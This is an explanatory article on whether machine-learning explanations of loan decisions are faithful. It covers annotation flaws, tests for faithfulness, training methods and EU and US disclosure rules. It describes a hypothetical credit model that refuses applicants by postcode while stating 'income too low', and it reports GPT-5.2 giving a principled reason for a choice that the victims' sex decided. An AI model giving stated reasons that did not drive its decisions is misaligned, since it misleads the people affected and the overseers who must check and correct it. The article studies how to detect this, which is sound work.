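Annotators who write hundreds of explanations start to repeat themselves. Many e-SNLI workers filled in templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which reveals that the label is "neutral" but doesn't explain why. Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, searched for close matches and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that matched. Some repetition remained, and *NILE* (2020) removed about another 3% by dropping every training explanation that contained the whole premise or hypothesis.

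Models learn the templates readily because predictable words lower the loss. For one pair about three young men facing a camera, two of Camburu and colleagues' networks chose "neutral", and both explanations began with "Just because". A lender's equivalent would be "This application does not meet our criteria", which fits every refusal, so a model could predict the label from it very well. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) tries to keep machine-written explanations from giving away the label by forbidding the large model to use "yes", "no", "true", "false" or their synonyms before the final answer. A similar rule for loans would have to cover many more phrases, since even "unfortunately" reveals a refusal.

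A model's explanations can also contradict one another. One applicant might read that eight months in a job is too short, and another that eight months shows stability. The word-level loss doesn't prevent this, because it compares each explanation only with the annotator's text for that case. One of the e-SNLI networks generated the false rule "One can not be looking and eating simultaneously" to explain a correct label, and nothing in its training would stop it from generating an explanation that relies on the opposite rule in another case. Human ratings like those for G-TEx miss such conflicts because raters judge one case at a time. A lender could look for them by comparing the explanations for pairs of applicants with similar records and different decisions. In designs with separate outputs, the lender should also check that each explanation fits its label.

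Models can pick up the annotators' mistakes too. After the templates had been rewritten, Camburu and colleagues still judged 9.6% of the e-SNLI explanations wrong, and 19.6% of those for implied hypotheses. A proper explanation of an implication justifies every new element in the hypothesis, but annotators had an incentive to keep their answers short and often mentioned only one. One of the networks made the same mistake with the three young men. It correctly decided that the premise implied the hypothesis but gave only the easiest of the three reasons required, that young men are people.

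A large model makes fewer careless omissions, but Hsieh and colleagues warn that the small model can inherit its biases. Shi and colleagues found that a large model writes redundant and incoherent explanations when it has to justify a wrong label, so they had three commercial models vote on every label and asked people to review the labels that the majority disagreed with. In a loan archive, this check would catch refusals that a clerk had entered by mistake. It would also flag unusual decisions that an officer had made for good reason, so the reviewer should be someone who can ask the officer.

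## Testing whether the stated reason produced the decision

Correcting an archive's labels and reasons improves a model's training data, but the model can learn to give perfect reasons and still decide on other grounds. This is because the training loss rewards agreement with the annotator's reason but has no term for whether that reason affected the predicted label.

A model can predict the same reasons as the annotator while something else determines its decisions. This is possible whenever the other factor usually occurs together with the reason. A high score for predicted reasons therefore does not show that they are faithful. One example is enough to prove that this can happen, but it does not show how often, so a lender has to test its own model.

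### A model that refuses by postcode

Suppose a lender has an archive of 1,000 applications, 200 of them from one district.

| | Low income | Adequate income |
|---|---|---|
| In the district | 180 | 20 |
| Elsewhere | 20 | 780 |

The model refuses everyone from the district and approves everyone else. It gives "income too low" as the reason for every refusal. The officers would give that reason for 180 of the 200 refusals, so by their standard the predicted reason is right 90% of the time. But doubling the income on all 200 applications changes none of the decisions, while changing the applicants' postcodes to ones outside the district turns every refusal into an approval.

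A model could end up like this in two ways. The officers may have refused people by postcode themselves, perhaps without noticing, and written "income too low" whenever the file supported it. The model then gets all 1,000 labels right. Or the officers may have decided by income, which they read from payslips, while the archive contains only the applicants' own rough estimates. The postcode then predicts the decisions better than the recorded income does, and the model wrongly refuses the 20 better-paid people in the district and wrongly approves the 20 low-paid people elsewhere. Its overall accuracy is still 96%. A lender who went back to the payslips could discover the problem by checking accuracy for those 40 people alone, which is 0%. That check would not reveal the problem if the officers themselves used the postcode, because the labels would contain the same bias.

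Training a model to predict the reasons more accurately would not make them the cause of its decisions. Suppose officers refused applicants by postcode but wrote "too little time in the job" as the reason for the 20 better-paid ones. A model could learn to use income to choose a reason and give the same reason as the officers every time, even though the postcode still determined every decision.

In all three forms of TED, a model can refuse an applicant because of their postcode but give low income as the reason. If each pair of label and reason is a class, the postcode can raise the scores of all the refusal classes together, so that income affects only which of them scores highest. A concept bottleneck is stricter because it computes the label from the concepts, but the network may predict the concept "low income" from the postcode. Correcting the income on the form would then leave the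 decision unchanged, even though changing the concept by hand would change it.

### The reply from TED's developers

Hind and colleagues start from the way people justify their actions to each other. They point out that outside mathematics, nobody has a formal test of whether such a justification is valid. They want an explanation to increase trust in the decision, to be no more complex than the reader can follow, and to use the terms of the reader's field. A faithful account of a large network might do none of these. They think methods that examine the model are better suited to developers, and their own to the people who use or receive decisions.

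This reply is convincing when readers can check the reason. A pathologist who reads "poorly formed glands" can look at the tissue, and if the glands are poorly formed, the grade is justified regardless of what the network computed. A loan officer who makes the final decision can confirm that an income is below the lender's minimum and refuse the loan for that reason. The reply is also persuasive when the features mean nothing to people, as with the chemical measurements in the odour experiment.

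It is much less convincing when the reader needs to predict the model's behavior, as a refused applicant does when deciding what to change. An applicant from the district who finds a better-paid job and reapplies will be refused again. The explanation has also led to an unwarranted increase in this person's trust in the model.

Hind and colleagues quote European guidance in their support. It lets organisations omit a complex explanation of their algorithms if they tell people about the rationale or "the criteria relied on in reaching the decision". The guidance does support simple wording, but the postcode model relies only on the postcode, so "income too low" would not meet even this relaxed standard.

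### Changing the named factor

The most direct test is to change whatever the explanation names and see whether the decision changes:

1. Take a sample of refusals and note the reason for each.
2. Change the named factor to a value that officers would accept. Update everything computed from it, such as the ratio of debt payments to income.
3. Run the model again and record both the decision and the probability of refusal.
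4. Do the same with a factor that the explanation does not name, for comparison.

For the postcode model, step 3 gives 200 unchanged decisions out of 200, which settles the matter.

Most results are harder to interpret. Suppose a different model refuses anyone who earns less than $2,500 a month or has been in their job for less than a year. It would refuse an applicant who earns $2,000 and started six months ago on either ground. Raising the income alone does not change the refusal, so the test counts "income too low" as unfaithful, although the low income was enough to cause a refusal. Changing both factors together would reveal this. The opposite error can occur for applicants close to the boundary, where a small rise in income may reverse the refusal even if the postcode contributed most of the refusal score. This is why the comparison in step 4 matters.

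Editing the input cannot test a reason such as "loan information is not trustworthy", because no field can be changed to make it false. Edited cases can also be so unusual that the model's output for them is uninformative. When Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied an existing editing method to breast cancer records in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, it produced medically inconsistent patients. They also object that changing one factor at a time cannot test how a model combines several.

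A related test compares the features that affect the label with the features that affect the reason, assuming they match if the explanation is faithful. A false reason can still pass this test. If the postcode model uses the postcode to choose both the label and the reason "income too low", the two sets of features match even though the reason is false.

### Inserting a word

A common way to test written explanations, used to score G-TEx, is to insert a word into the input and, if the decision changes, check whether the new explanation mentions that word. A tester might add "temporary" before "job" in 1,000 loan applications. If 100 decisions change and 70 of the new explanations do not mention that the job is temporary, the failure rate is 70% among changed decisions and 7% overall.

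The test is easy to automate because the tester knows what changed. But an explanation that repeats the whole application always passes, since it mentions every word, influential or not. An explanation that refers to "insecure work" may fail if the software looks only for "temporary". The test also covers only the inserted words, so a model that refuses applications based on postcode could pass every time unless the tester inserts a postcode. And the test doesn't suit TED's fixed list of reasons, which may have no entry for the inserted word.

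Another version adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that the answer is probably A, and checks whether the explanation mentions the hint's influence. Mayne and colleagues warn that this test becomes less informative as models improve. If a model ignores the hint, the tester has nothing to check, even though the model's explanations may be no more faithful than before.

### Predicting the model's next decision

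Mayne and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, as a faithful explanation should. This test does not depend on catching the model in a mistake.

1. A language model answers a yes-or-no question about a case, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and explains its answer.
2. The tester picks a similar case from the same dataset, with at most two features different.
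3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the original case, the answer and the similar case. It predicts the first model's answer to the similar case.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. The first model answers the question about the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

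normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 6 of the 20 percentage points available, or 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they lowered the predictor's accuracy.

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, employee turnover, income and moral dilemmas. Explanations from every model raised the predictors' accuracy. Averaged over five predictors, the increase was 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain varied more between datasets than between models, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models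 gave more useful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model sometimes answers the same question differently, so even a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the average normalised gain for the three strongest models in each family.

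| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making. But the borrowed explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit, even though their writers had no information about the inner workings of the model being explained and only gave a sensible justification for the same answer. Language models probably weigh evidence about diabetes or income in similar ways, so a general account of what matters helps predict all of them. A loan officer's reason might work equally well if the model usually decides as officers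 do. A lender who runs this test should therefore compare the model's reasons with reasons from someone who has never seen the model.

Some explanations made the predictions worse. For the ten models with published figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle sounded reasonable, but the victims' sex decided the outcome, much as the postcode does in the lending example.

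Misleading explanations did not usually involve protected characteristics. On the income data, they were more common when the similar case differed in education or occupation, but differences in race, sex or age had no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant features, and see little sign that the models are hiding social bias.

But the prediction test would fail to expose the postcode model. An observer who reads "income too low" will expect refusals for low incomes and approvals for adequate ones, and will be right about 960 of the 1,000 applications. If the observer's accuracy without the reason was 80%, the reason adds 16 of a possible 20 percentage points, a normalised gain of 80%. This is more than twice the gain of the best model in the study, even though the stated reason never affects a decision. Mayne and colleagues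 take their similar cases from real data to keep them realistic, but real data also preserve the link between income and postcode. The observer would be wrong about all 40 applicants whose income and postcode do not go together. The lender should score the predictions for such applicants separately, and create artificial applicants if the archive has too few.

### Explanations built from the model's own behaviour

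A developer can change the source of the annotations rather than test reasons after training. For each refusal, a program could alter one feature at a time, find which change most lowers the probability of refusal, and attach that feature as the explanation. It would annotate all 200 of the postcode model's refusals with "postcode", a reason no officer would have written.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with text. They blanked out each word of an input in turn and measured

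influence of a word = probability of the predicted label with the word − probability without it

The researchers used the most influential word in each text to build explanations in three styles. The first names the word, the second repeats the text with the word blanked out, and the third replaces the word with one that should change the label. For "I hate waking up early", these are "hate", the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and "I love waking up early". The researchers then trained two versions of the language model Tulu 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 of these explanations for each combination of task and style. The tasks were judging the sentiment of social media posts, natural language inference, and sorting news by topic.

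An explanation passed the test if editing the input as the explanation indicated changed the model's label. The table shows the larger model's pass rates on sentiment. Training used only one-word explanations.

| Style | One word, before training | One word, after | Any number of words, before | Any number of words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% | 23.4% | 43.5% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% | 20.4% | 12.5% | 17.4% |
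| Replace it | 30.3% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 49.7% |

These rates look low partly because the test is hard. Blanking out the most influential word changed the label in only 30.4% of the training examples that Doi and colleagues checked, because the rest of the text often supports the same label. With only two labels, blanking out any other single word can't change the label more often. A pass rate of 25.5% is therefore fairly close to the 30.4% limit, although the two figures come from different texts and training also changed the model.

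One-word explanations became more faithful in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. Training the models on correct labels instead mostly left faithfulness unchanged or reduced it, so the improvement seems to have come from training on explanations.

After the larger model learned to name influential words for sentiment, its pass rate rose by 7.2 points on inference and 4.4 points on news, even though it had seen no such explanations for those tasks. The other two styles, blanking words out and replacing them, did not transfer reliably between tasks. Naming words was also the only style that improved consistently when Doi and colleagues compared explanations with equal numbers of words. Transfer between styles was better. On sentiment, a model that had learned only to name words also improved at the other two styles, which suggests that it had learned more than a format. All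 three styles concern individual words, though, and explaining in a full sentence why a loan is risky is much harder.

Training also affected the decisions. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but after the larger model learned to name influential words, its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% on news and from 81.4% to 65.3% on inference. It rose from 71.2% to 78.8% on sentiment. Few lenders would accept losses that large for better explanations. The losses also undermine the method, because the annotations describe the model before training. The trained model labels many examples differently, so it may depend on different words.

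Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, avoid this problem by leaving the original model alone and training a second network to explain it. The second network gives an importance score to each part of an input, such as a word, a patch of an image or a column of a table. Its training has four steps:

1. Run between 8 and 14 existing explanation methods on each input.
2. Discard near duplicates, and keep only the explanations that pass a threshold on all ten of a set of faithfulness metrics. These metrics remove or restore parts of the input and compare the effect on the model's output with the importance scores.
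3. Train the explainer to imitate the explanations that remain.
4. Gradually shift to a second objective, which rewards the explainer when the total score of the removed parts correlates with the measured change in the output.

DeepFaith was tested on 12 tasks with images, text and tables. It had the best average rank across the ten metrics in ten of them and tied for best in the other two. But Guo and colleagues had used the same ten metrics to select its training examples, which gave it an advantage. They also allowed LIME and Kernel SHAP, two of the best-known other methods in the comparison, only ten samples per explanation. Both methods estimate importance from random changes to the input, so using so few samples makes their estimates noisy.

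The theory is also weaker than it seems, because the proof that one set of scores would be best on all ten metrics assumes that scores with the necessary property exist. In the earlier example of an applicant with a low income and a new job, removing either problem alone changes nothing, while removing both leads to approval. No two scores that are simply added together can reproduce that pattern.

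DeepFaith's explainer runs without the original model after training. This makes it fast, but if the lender updates the credit model, the explainer will still describe the old one. Speed is hardly a reason to take that risk with tabular data. On health records, DeepFaith took 0.12 milliseconds per case, while removing features and measuring the effect directly took 0.56. A lender whose model uses a few dozen features can measure their effects on each refusal directly, then explain the ones that mattered in officers' wording, without having to predict what an officer would have said.

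### What lenders must disclose

A European court case depended on much the same distinction. According to heise online's *ECJ: Credit rating agencies must justify decisions on request*, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union says in its press release that an Austrian court had found that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

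In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in case C-203/22, that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The passage, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, also requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible. People must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. Handing over a complex formula or an algorithm is not enough, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

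An officer's wording would help a lender meet the requirement to be intelligible, but a learned reason may not describe what the system "actually applied", and in the postcode case it does not. The right exists to let people contest automated decisions, but an applicant who reads "income too low" would dispute the income figure when the real issue is the postcode. Even a faithful reason may not be enough if it names one factor and leaves out the other data that affected the score.

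The US rule that a refusal notice must describe the factors "actually considered or scored" leads to a similar result. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) says that the duty is the same whatever technology a lender uses, and that not understanding one's own model is no defence. Lenders must include every factor that was a principal reason. A footnote adds that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. TED's reasons are not meant to approximate the model, so they seem to need validation at least as much. Using a fixed list of reasons does not protect a lender either, because the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) holds reasons ticked on the sample form to the same standard.

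The CFPB has since archived its web page for the 2023 circular, but the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The July 2026 edition of the CFPB's examination manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), still requires lenders to give the specific principal reason or tell applicants that they have 60 days to request it. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that a circular of May 5, 2026 confirms that the duty applies when lenders use machine-learning models, including proprietary ones.

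The CFPB did change another part of Regulation B in 2026. It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could count as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group. The change took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The manual now says that lenders may consider any information as long as they do not intend to discriminate on a prohibited basis. A lender without that intent may therefore be able to use postcodes under Regulation B, but its refusal notice must still disclose that it used them. Meanwhile, PYMNTS reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

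A learned reason therefore does not satisfy either set of rules on its own. A lender could treat it as a draft, measure which factors changed that applicant's score, and hold back the notice if the named factor had no effect. The lender has to do this for every refusal because the duty applies to each applicant, and if 90% of the reasons are accurate, one notice in ten is still wrong.

If an officer makes the decision and the model only advises, the notice has to give the officer's reason. A predicted reason is acceptable if the officer checked it and refused the application on that ground. If the officer simply followed the recommendation, it seems the applicant should be told the factors behind the recommendation.
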